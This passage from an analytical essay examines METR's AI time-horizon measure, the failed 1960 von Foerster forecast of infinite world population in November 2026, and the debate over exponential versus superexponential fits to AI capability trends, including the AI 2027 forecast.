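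To find a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating. Where it lacks usable times, it estimates the length. AI agents then attempt each task several times, and a program scores every attempt as a success or failure. For each AI, METR fits the curve

probability of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

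Here t is the task's length in human time, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. The fit determines β, the steepness of the curve, and h, the 50% time horizon. When t = h, the bracket is zero, so the probability is one half.

The formula implies that the odds of success are (h/t)^β. If β = 1, an AI with a one-hour horizon has odds of ten to one on a six-minute task and one to ten on a ten-hour task. Its 80% horizon, where the odds are four to one, is 15 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original paper, fits this pattern very closely, with horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and about 15 minutes at 80%.

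The formula doesn't include the time the AI takes, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can work alone for two hours. An AI is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

Task length is also not the same as difficulty for people. In episode 47 of the AXRP podcast, host Daniel Filan points out that people who can solve a simple differential equation may do so in about the time others need to multiply two-digit numbers by hand. David Rein of METR replies that the measure deliberately leaves out how much expertise a task requires. It is meant to capture something closer to how many actions an AI can string together, because models that solve olympiad mathematics have still failed at long but ordinary chores.

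How METR treats human times also affects the measured horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error that multiplied every horizon by the same factor would not change doubling times or any critical time, because it would be equivalent to a change of units.

### The horizon as a rating

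A tenfold increase in the horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They assumed that tasks that take humans longer are harder for AI, but not how much harder. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

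They also estimated each AI's ability directly, as a score. The score minus a task's difficulty is proportional to the logarithm of the AI's odds of success. This is the model behind chess ratings, with tasks as the opponents. The model doesn't fix the scale's zero point or unit, and when these are chosen to match, the scores are almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons. An exponentially growing horizon is therefore much like exponentially growing chess strength, which is a straight line on the rating scale.

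This lets the horizon reach infinity while ability stays finite. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the existing relationship between time and difficulty may not hold for longer tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that a task of L hours has difficulty 10 − 10/L. One-hour tasks have difficulty 0, ten-hour tasks 9, and hundred-hour tasks 9.9. If an AI's ability starts at 0 and rises by one point a year, its horizon after t years is 10/(10 − t) hours, the same hyperbola as before. After ten years its ability is 10, just one point higher than a year earlier, but it has at least an even chance of completing a task of any length.

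A flat success curve has a similar effect. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) shows that the same small improvement in success rates can produce very different gains in task length, depending on the slope of the curve. In METR's formula, raising the odds of success by half at every length multiplies the horizon by 1.5^(1/β), which is 1.5-fold growth when β is 1 and nearly 58-fold when β is 0.1.

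### An infinite time horizon

Ord argues that an infinite horizon would just mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's benchmark, however long the task. This follows if an AI has a constant chance of failing in each hour's worth of human work. Its success rate then falls exponentially with task length. Its 50% horizon is about 0.69 times its mean time between failures, so the horizon can become infinite only if the AI stops failing.

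Strictly, the definition requires less, since an AI that succeeded on 60% of tasks of every length would have an infinite 50% horizon. It would have no 80% horizon, because its success rate wouldn't reach 80% at any task length. This is plausible because failures seem to depend partly on the particular task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks lasting between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

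On either reading, an infinite horizon requires far less than infinite intelligence. Kwa and colleagues point out that artificial general intelligence (AGI), if it could do every task human experts can with at least a 50% success rate, would have an infinite 50% horizon by definition. They conclude that if anyone builds such a system, the horizon's long-run trend will be faster than exponential, with a vertical asymptote on the date the system is deployed. This argument requires no feedback loop, since the horizon would still blow up if people did all the research at a steady pace. A superexponential horizon trend is therefore weak evidence that AI is improving itself.

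An AI with an infinite horizon might still fall short of people at some things. Ord suggests that it could lack creativity or the ability to keep learning on the job, and that other systems might solve much harder problems with much less computing power. Horizons also vary by type of task. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software and research tasks, partly because the models were poor at interpreting images.

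The measure becomes hard to interpret for very long tasks. The same note raises the question of whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person on a three-year project with ordinary feedback from a manager, or would have to do the whole project alone. The tasks it discusses involve no interaction with people, so the data don't show which is true.

High reliability is just as hard to establish. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a flawless AI would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

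Ord adds that the horizon is a duration, so its blow-up wouldn't make research infinitely fast. An AI that can carry out a project of any length may still need months to train its successor.

### Efficiency or intelligence

Most economic models of automated research avoid these problems by using A to mean computational efficiency. Efficiency has a meaningful scale, since an AI that is twice as efficient does the same work with half the computing power. Researchers can also roughly estimate it, and it feeds directly into the research loop.

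Ord also argues for it on the grounds that a model with efficiency gains alone is something of a lower bound on how explosive progress could be, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent at every stage, and the best strategy presumably includes some work on each. That seems right if the rest of the model is accurate. But the models typically start from AI that can already do all the research, and many leave out the computing power needed for experiments. Those assumptions could overstate growth by more than leaving out gains in intelligence understates it.

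Measuring only efficiency also treats quantity as a substitute for quality. Tadepalli objects that in the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli separates capability from efficiency, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it, because within a single task, adequate work done efficiently enough still counts the same as brilliant work.

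The benefit of more attempts depends on whether anyone can check the answers. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. In a thousand attempts, it has a better than 99.99% chance of producing at least one correct answer, which an automatic checker can pick out. Without a checker, someone has to find the ten or so correct answers among the thousand, and choosing one at random succeeds only 1% of the time.

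Training has the same dependence. Ord notes that much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can verify, and that performance may plateau on problems where it can't. AI might therefore remain worse than people at some kinds of thinking even after a completed blow-up in efficiency.

The evidence on this is mixed. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for "messiness", such as unclear feedback or a changing environment. AI did worse on messier tasks, but among tasks shorter than an hour, success rates had risen by about 40 percentage points since January 2023 in both the messier and the cleaner half. However, a program could score even the messy tasks, and none had more than 8 of the 16 kinds of messiness. Writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

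More recent tests include tasks that require judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November update of its capability measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for the update, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a weakness in current models, but not whether more computing power would fix it.

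The weakness matters for efficiency models too, because AI research includes work that is hard to check. For example, it can take a long time to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. If AI can't learn to make such choices well, people will remain a bottleneck and efficiency growth will slow.

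## The 1960 forecast that population would become infinite in November 2026

World population is easier to measure than AI capability because a head count has a natural unit. It also provides the best-known critical time that has already passed. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbola to about two thousand years of population estimates and calculated that the number of people would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The actual population on that date was about 8.3 billion.

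### The data and the formula

Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, because its members compete for food and space. Von Foerster and two colleagues suggested that people might be an exception. People can communicate, so they can cooperate until humanity acts almost like a single player in a game against nature, and a larger population might play that game better. The growth rate would then rise with the number of people, N:

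dN/dt = aN^(1+1/k)

This is the power law from earlier with ε = 1/k, so N is proportional to 1/(t* − t)^k.

The three authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and left out any that seemed to be copies of others. A least-squares fit gave

N = 1.79 × 10^11/(2026.87 − t)^0.990

The stated error was 5.50 years for the critical time and 0.009 for the exponent. The fitted values make ε about 1.01, so the curve is almost exactly the hyperbola 1/(t* − t). The curve typically missed the population estimates by about 7%, which is impressive given how little we know about ancient populations.

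Under this formula, each doubling takes about half of the time left before t*. (The paper gives the fraction as 0.445, but its equations imply 0.503.) Starting in 1960, the next doubling would take about 34 years and the one after that about 17. By 2016, a doubling would take about five and a half years.

The authors were confident partly because they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation, counting years from the start of the Common Era. Measured in doublings, the extrapolation was far larger, because the fitted population had doubled fewer than five times in all those centuries and had to double infinitely many times in the remaining 69 years.

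### How seriously the authors meant the date

The forecast date, 2026.87, falls on 13 November, which was von Foerster's birthday. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen calls the exact day a joke and points to the margin of error of five and a half years. The date was also conditional, since the 1960 paper's subtitle says that population will approach infinity if it grows as it has over the last two millennia.

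The paper has other jokes. It extrapolates backwards to a population of one, a hypothetical Adam, about 200 billion years ago, far longer than any estimate of the age of the universe. Extrapolating forwards, it says that technology would always keep up with the demand for food, so our descendants would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". Because the growth is hyperbolic, most of the crowding would happen very late. A month before doomsday, the formula gives about 2 trillion people, or 40,000 per square mile of land. On the last day, each person would have about two square metres.

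Despite the paper's jokes, von Foerster and his coauthors were serious in proposing a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism to hold population constant, as a thermostat does temperature. This would mean roughly halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. They thought it would be extraordinarily difficult to set up. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the paper with von Foerster, whose aim was to show that a model with fixed parameters was hopeless and that people should act before finite resources forced them to.

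Many readers missed this. The historian MacEachern (2026) recounts in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that newspapers and magazines around the world covered the article. The authors also defended their mathematics when critics called the work ridiculous, so treating the whole paper as satire would be too generous. They seem to have believed that the curve described the past, and that it would describe the future if nobody intervened.

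### Why a hyperbola fitted the past

The economist Michael Kremer gave a more precise reason than "cooperation" for the growth rate to rise in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), which combines two older ideas. The first is Malthus's view that population grows until it reaches the number of people that existing technology can feed. The second is that every person has some chance of inventing something that others can use without using it up.

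In the simplest version, population N is proportional to the level of technology A, and the growth rate of A is proportional to N. Twice as many people have twice as many ideas, so technology improves at twice the rate. Since N rises in step with A, its growth rate is also proportional to N:

dN/dt = gN²

The solution is a hyperbola. The model has the same feedback loop as the models of automated AI research, with people in place of AI systems. In the notation of Jones's equation, λ is 1 and β is 0, so ideas never get harder to find.

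Kremer also had evidence for the mechanism that didn't depend on the shape of the curve. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas separated several human populations for about ten thousand years. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have developed better technology in that time. By 1500, the ranking roughly matched the theory, with Eurasia and Africa first, then the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. Only a handful of regions can be compared this way, and they differed in many other ways. Critics also object that a few places and periods, such as ancient Greece, Song China and industrial England, produced more inventions than their share of the population would predict.

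Others explain the same curve differently. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, derive the N² from the number of possible pairs of people, because reproduction takes two. This seems less plausible than Kremer's account, since it implies that people have more children just because there are more potential partners in the world. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, attributes the hyperbolic growth after 1700 to fossil fuels and shows that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose almost in proportion to population between 1700 and 2000.

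At least four explanations for the growth (cooperation, ideas, pairs and fuel) lead to roughly the same equation, so a good fit to the population data can't show which is right. The choice matters for forecasting because each explanation suggests a different reason for the growth to stop.

### What happened

The table compares the formula's predictions with actual population. The actual population figures for 1975 and 2000 are rounded UN estimates, the 2020 figure is from Bellina and colleagues, and the latest is from TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

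| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula's annual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14% |
| October 2026 | about 2,000 | 8.3 | over 1,000% |

The formula was about 12% too low in 1975 and about 12% too high in 2000, and its forecast overtook the actual population in about 1994. That is a good forecast over forty years for a curve with three fitted parameters. Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the formula's forecast in that year, halfway between the paper's publication and the forecast date. Shendruk (2026) likewise finds in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the formula held until the 1990s.

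But growth had stopped following the hyperbola long before that. World population growth peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year, well above the formula's 1.6%, and then began to fall. By the mid-1970s it had dropped below the formula's rate, which was still rising. Population stayed above the curve for almost two more decades only because it had grown so fast in the 1960s.

Someone who checked only the forecast's population total in 1990 could have been badly misled into thinking the law still held. The formula gave 5.0 billion people, about 5% below the actual number, which was a smaller error than it typically made on the data used to fit it. But the law had already failed, because it implied growth of 2.7% a year when the actual rate was under 2% and falling.

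It was already possible in 1960 to calculate that the hyperbola had to fail by about 2007, twenty years before its critical time. The highest birth rates recorded in any country are around 50 per thousand people a year, so a population with that birth rate and no deaths would grow at about 5% a year. The formula reaches 5% in 2007. The hyperbola actually failed about thirty years before 2007, for a different reason.

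Growth slowed because people had fewer children. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster hadn't allowed for people choosing to do so. This is true of the formula, but the paper did recommend smaller families. The authors didn't foresee that birth rates would fall in most of the world without a global peoplo-stat.

In Kremer's terms, the link from ideas to people broke. For most of history, better technology soon led to a larger population. Once technology improved fast enough for incomes to rise and stay high, parents began to have fewer children, and population stopped growing in step with technology. Kremer's full model allows for this because its population growth rate rises with income at first and then falls. More people may have continued to produce more ideas throughout.

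Yakovenko proposes a more physical explanation, that the time scale of population growth can't become much shorter than a human lifetime. This resembles Ord's argument about minimum generation times, and a limit like this would eventually have stopped the acceleration. But it doesn't explain why birth rates fell so far below what biology allows.

### How the critical time moved

For a hyperbola with ε close to 1, the time left until the critical time is 1 divided by the current growth rate. In the mid-1960s, growth of just over 2% a year implied a critical time a little less than 50 years away, before 2026. In 2020, growth of about 1% implied a critical time a century away, in about 2120, which is more than 100 years later than the date implied 55 years earlier.

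More careful fits also give different dates. In 2001, the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette put the critical time at 2052, give or take ten years. Yakovenko reports that they tried three fixed dates on population data up to 2000 and found the best exponent for each. The exponent was 0.88 for a critical time of 2030, 1.01 for 2040, and 1.14 for 2050. All three curves described the past reasonably well, because a small change in the exponent can make up for a ten-year shift in the date.

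Yakovenko's own fit uses data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and finds that no single hyperbola covers it. Until about 1700, population follows the law

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

with T = 2,800 years. This has the same form as the earlier mixture of human and AI research, an exponential part plus a power-law part, and it also blows up, but not until the year 3130. Around 1693 the parameters change, growth becomes about four times as fast, and the critical time jumps forward to 2030.

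That result undermines a claim in the 1960 paper. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, with the population data of the time, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. (Bellina and colleagues misread these margins as the number of years each ruler would have predicted were left until doomsday.) The margins are valid only if population growth followed one law throughout. If Yakovenko is right, an observer in 1700 with good data and the right equation would have been wrong by about 1,100 years, because the Industrial Revolution could not have been predicted from the earlier data.

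Yakovenko modifies the hyperbola to describe the slowdown, so that population peaks in 2030 instead of becoming infinite. The predicted maximum is 8.23 billion, which the real population has already passed. (Yakovenko fitted World Bank figures, which are only slightly lower than the UN's.) The UN's 2024 projections put the peak in the mid-2080s.

Bellina and colleagues fit a simple hyperbola to the years 1000 to 2020 and get a critical time of about 2084. They require the curve to pass through the 2020 population, so the recent slowdown makes the date later. Their stated error of 0.6 years is valid only if the hyperbola is correct. There is good reason to doubt that it is, because their curve implies about 120 million extra people a year for the early 2020s, while the actual increase averaged about 75 million.

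Several researchers have turned to world output instead, which can keep accelerating when population doesn't, since a richer world can pay for more research. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, adds random shocks to a power law to produce a range of possible explosion dates, with a median of 2047. Bellina and colleagues get about 2048 by fitting output between 700 and 2018 with growth proportional to the 3/2 power of output, or ε = 0.5. Both fits rely on broadly the same kind of historical reconstruction, so their agreement provides less support than independent estimates would. An earlier fit to output per person gave 2005.

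| Fit | Data | Critical time |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | population, 0 to 1958 | 2026.9 ± 5.5 |
| Johansen and Sornette | population and economic data | 2052 ± 10 |
| Yakovenko, before the change | population, 10,000 BCE to 1700 | 3130 |
| Yakovenko, after the change | population, 1700 to 2023 | 2030 |
| Bellina and colleagues | population, 1000 to 2020 | 2084 ± 0.6 |
| Roodman | world output | 2047 (median) |
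| Bellina and colleagues | world output, 700 to 2018 | 2048 ± 0.4 |

The dates projected for infinite population mostly differ by far more than their stated errors. They depend more on which years are included and how the slowdown is treated than on scatter in the data.

### What the failure is evidence against

The hyperbola described a real pattern, and for about forty years its forecasts were more accurate than exponential growth would have been. An exponential starting from the formula's 1960 value and growing at its 1960 rate of 1.5% a year would have given 5.0 billion people in 2000, which was 18% too low, while the hyperbola was 12% too high. By 2020, the exponential would have been 13% too low, and the hyperbola gave more than three times the actual population.

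The model's good fit did not show that growth would slow. As Bellina and colleagues point out, simple growth models leave out the outside factors that cause a slowdown, so they can't predict one, and the date at which they reach infinity has almost no bearing on when growth slows. A model that includes a slowdown can still get the timing wrong. The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza replaced the hyperbola with a curve that levels off, and in 1996 he predicted that the yearly increase in population would peak around 2007. According to Yakovenko, Kapitza later changed the date to 2000, after the peak had happened.

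The forecast's failure does not show that feedback models in general are wrong. If Kremer is right, people and technology did reinforce each other for thousands of years, and the feedback weakened when one identifiable part of it changed. A forecaster who had asked what each part depended on might at least have noticed that parents could decide to have fewer children, which could not be learned from the population totals.

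The feedback loop in AI research does not depend on how many children people choose to have, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. But other links in the loop could weaken, including the one from more researchers to more discoveries, which Kremer's simple model assumes.

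## Exponential and superexponential fits to AI capability data

METR's time horizon, the best-known data series for AI capability, goes back only to 2019, whereas estimates of world population go back thousands of years. When Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025, it had been doubling about every seven months, and METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is roughly half that. Growth laws with a critical time imply that doubling times keep shrinking, but a single lasting speed-up or a change in the test tasks could also explain the shorter doubling time.

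### METR's measurements

In the 2025 data, growth looked exponential. The growth rate for 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of the rate for the whole period since 2019. METR reports that an exponential fitted those data much better than a hyperbola or a straight line. It also rejects logistic curves, because growth has shown no sign of slowing and tiny changes in early data can enormously change a logistic's ceiling. However, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions that growth may already have sped up in 2024, with the doubling time falling to four months.

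METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the test suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The table gives the doubling time of the 50% horizon on both suites, with confidence intervals where METR reports them.

| Models released since | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
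| 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR's update of 20 November 2026 puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. According to Newsroom America, the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the original suite.

METR needed longer tasks because its old ones had become too easy. The next table shows how the uncertainty grew as models improved. The first five values are from January 2026 and the last is from March.

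| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

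The interval for Opus 4.6 spans more than three and a half doublings, or about a year of progress at the recent pace. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the suite had only 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few tasks that the model always fails, it is hard to tell where its limit is. METR had also measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, and the rest are guesses. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Understanding AI).

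Choices in the analysis also matter more as fewer tasks in the suite remain hard for new models. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had changed earlier ones less. (The January values above predate the fix.) Because such an error affects recent models more, it changes the slope of the trend as well as the levels. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite.

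### What a shorter doubling time could mean

Part of the change comes from the new tasks. For models released since 2023, the switch from the old suite to the new one cut the doubling time from 165 to 131 days. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the early estimates and raising the later ones makes the trend line steeper, even though the models haven't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

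The new tasks can't fully explain the fall in doubling time, because it also gets shorter from top to bottom of each column in the first table, where the suite stays almost the same. The two columns aren't independent evidence, however, because 155 tasks appear in both suites (*Within-task hazards of AI agents*, 2026).

A single change in the growth rate can make the column fall, so a falling column doesn't show steady acceleration either. If the horizon doubled every seven months until the end of 2023 and every four months from then on, the average doubling time at the end of 2025 would be 5.8 months since the start of 2019, 4.7 months since the start of 2023 and 4 months since the start of 2024. These averages fall much as METR's do.

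Periods that don't overlap are more informative. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The horizons in the second table also suggest that doubling times are getting shorter. Each doubling took about 5.7 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3.7 months from there to Opus 4.5, and only about two months from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. But the last figure is almost worthless, because the interval for Opus 4.6's horizon allows anything from no growth in those two and a half months to a doubling every three weeks.

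The November figure of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is no shorter than the 89 days that METR reported in January for models since 2024, though steady acceleration should have made it shorter. This is only weak evidence against steady acceleration, because the tasks again differ.

A single change of slope could plausibly have come from reinforcement learning, which AI developers began to expand very quickly from a small base around 2024. This expansion could last only until reinforcement learning took up a large share of their computing power, after which progress might return to its old pace. But forecasters who relied on the old pace underestimated progress. Cotra notes that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January 2026 Cotra predicted 24 hours, to allow for faster growth, but by March thought more than 100 hours was likely.

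METR's study of Anthropic used the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The scale works like a chess rating, so steady growth appears as a straight line. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

This estimate compares the slopes of two straight lines, so it can't show whether the second line is getting steeper. It also may not be the best description of the data. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the index and found that it also fits a sudden jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. METR argues against a jump alone, but not against this combination. More data would help, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic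 in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Keeping progress at twice its old pace may require more and more help from AI. Cotra points out that faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers grows only at its old rate. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's researchers would by now need to work about ten times as fast as they would without AI, and notes that staff informally report a factor of about 12. If that is right, a straight line at twice the old slope already reflects strong feedback, although it has no critical time.

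### Checks on the trend

Two reanalyses from late 2026 tested different parts of METR's method, and the exponential trend survived both.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their more flexible link between human time and difficulty by fitting it to some groups of tasks and predicting results on the rest. It did better than METR's approach on all 12 accuracy scores. The improvement came largely from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of these models' new horizon estimates are outside METR's original 95% intervals.

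The reanalysis also shows that repeated attempts provide less information than independent ones would. If attempts were independent, all of a model's attempts at a task would have the same result about 60% of the time. In the data, this happens 83% of the time, so a sixth attempt adds little information to the first five.

Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. Neither their statistical models nor METR's use release dates, so the method doesn't force the horizons onto a straight line when METR plots them over time on a logarithmic scale. But their warning about longer tasks applies to anything beyond the suite's limit of about 30 hours. If difficulty stopped rising with length there, the horizon would jump, and someone fitting a curve to it might mistake the jump for the start of a blow-up.

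The other reanalysis, by ErnestScribbler, examined the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. Allowing for their uncertainty widens the models' confidence intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. But the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, far too little to explain a fall from seven months to under four.

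METR may have given harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test. If so, the recorded times for the harder tasks are too short relative to those for the easy ones. Correcting this would lengthen the times for the hardest tasks and make the doubling time even shorter.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. The curves predict held-out results almost equally well and agree about the past, so neither comparison shows which one will fit the future, and their forecasts diverge sharply in later years.

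A different definition of the horizon can also produce a blow-up from fairly ordinary progress. Because people also fail more often on longer tasks, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the task length up to which an AI is more reliable than the people METR hired. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

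To see why it grows so fast, suppose the logarithm of a person's odds of success on a task of t hours is 1 − 0.5 ln t, and for an AI it is 2 − b ln t. The AI does better on short tasks, but if b is above 0.5 its reliability falls faster with length. The two are equally reliable when

ln t = 1/(b − 0.5)

If b is 1, the AI's horizon is 7.4 hours. If b falls to 0.75, the horizon is 55 hours, and if b falls to 0.6, it is about 22,000 hours. The horizon becomes infinite at b = 0.5 because that is the human value. The AI would then be somewhat more reliable than people at every task length, though both would still fail most very long tasks. METR's 50% horizon in this example is e^(2/b) hours, which rises only from 7.4 to 55 hours as b falls from 1 to 0.5.

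### The AI 2027 curve

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI could automate AI research and become superintelligent within a few years. They considered 2027 a plausible year for this, not their median forecast. One method in the accompanying timelines forecast extended METR's trend until AI could do all the coding at a leading AI company. The method put somewhat less than half of its weight on a superexponential curve and most of the rest on an exponential.

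On the superexponential curve, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next three take 4.05, 3.65 and 3.28 months, and the infinite series of doublings takes 4.5/0.1 = 45 months in total. This corresponds to an ε of about 0.15 in the power law, much lower than the 0.39 used earlier. The blow-up is still fairly close because the horizon is already doubling quickly.

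The 10% was a judgement rather than an estimate from data, and the result is very sensitive to it. The table shows how long the horizon takes to grow by various factors if each doubling takes 0%, 5%, 10% or 15% less time than the last.

| Shrinkage per doubling | 16-fold | 1,024-fold | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.0 months | 45.0 months | never |
| 5% | 16.7 months | 36.1 months | 90 months |
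| 10% | 15.5 months | 29.3 months | 45 months |
| 15% | 14.3 months | 24.1 months | 30 months |

If the curves start in late February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the critical time is August 2032 with 5% shrinkage, November 2028 with 10% and August 2027 with 15%. But even after a 16-fold gain, less than four months separate the fastest curve from the exponential. Measurements as noisy as METR's can't reliably separate them at that point. (The full forecast also allowed for AI speeding up research along the way, which brings the dates forward.)

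An exponential can also stay close to the AI 2027 curve for nearly two years. Suppose an exponential starts at the same time as the 10% curve and doubles every 3.6 months. By late November 2026, after 21 months, the superexponential has grown about 62-fold and the exponential 57-fold. By August 2027 the superexponential has grown about 1,400-fold and the exponential 320-fold, and by June 2028 the gains are nearly two million-fold and about 2,200-fold. November's doubling time is therefore close to what both curves would have produced so far.

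### The argument over its shape

The main argument for a superexponential shape was that doublings should get easier as tasks get longer. An AI that can do one-day tasks may lack many of the skills needed for two-day tasks, but a two-year project seems to require few skills that a one-year project doesn't. Cotra later developed a similar idea about dividing work. Debugging one failing test is almost impossible to split between several people, but a month of work divides fairly well, and a year of work nearly always should. If AI systems could manage such projects as teams, agents that reliably complete 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it.

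Like Kwa and colleagues, the authors argued that AGI would have an infinite horizon by definition. This is true, but it doesn't determine how fast the horizon doubles before AGI arrives. The horizon could grow exponentially for another decade and then become infinite with a single new model. The argument therefore doesn't support a 10% shrinkage or a 2025 start.

Later in 2025, a critic who writes as titotal published a long attack on the forecast. One objection was that the starting horizon hardly affects when the curve blows up. If the horizon in early 2025 had been one second instead of 15 minutes, the curve would still reach infinity after 45 months, provided that the first doubling still took 4.5 months. Any power law has this property, as the formula for its critical time showed, but it is awkward for a forecast presented as building on measured horizons. The blow-up date depends mainly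 on the doubling time, which is measured, and on how fast it shrinks, which is assumed.

titotal also objected that the curve doesn't match earlier data. Run backwards from early 2025, its doublings take 5 months, then 5.6, then 6.2, and the tenth takes almost 13. Those ten doublings take 84 months in total, whereas at METR's seven-month pace they would take 70. The revised horizons are kinder to the curve. On Time Horizon 1.1, the rise from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour took 23 months, and the curve implies 24. It would be a mistake to make much of this, since an exponential with a doubling time of 5.7 months passes through the same two points.

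To show how little the data constrain forecasts, titotal sketched six stories about AI progress that all fit METR's measurements. Growth was superexponential in one, but much slower in others.

The authors accepted some of titotal's corrections but defended the superexponential as a considered judgement. On this view, the model was meant to turn their beliefs about AI into dates, and nobody should expect a regression on a dozen or so data points to determine the curve's shape. That is a reasonable use of a model, but it means that the forecast gives little independent support to those beliefs, and that readers who doubt the argument about longer tasks have no reason to accept the curve.

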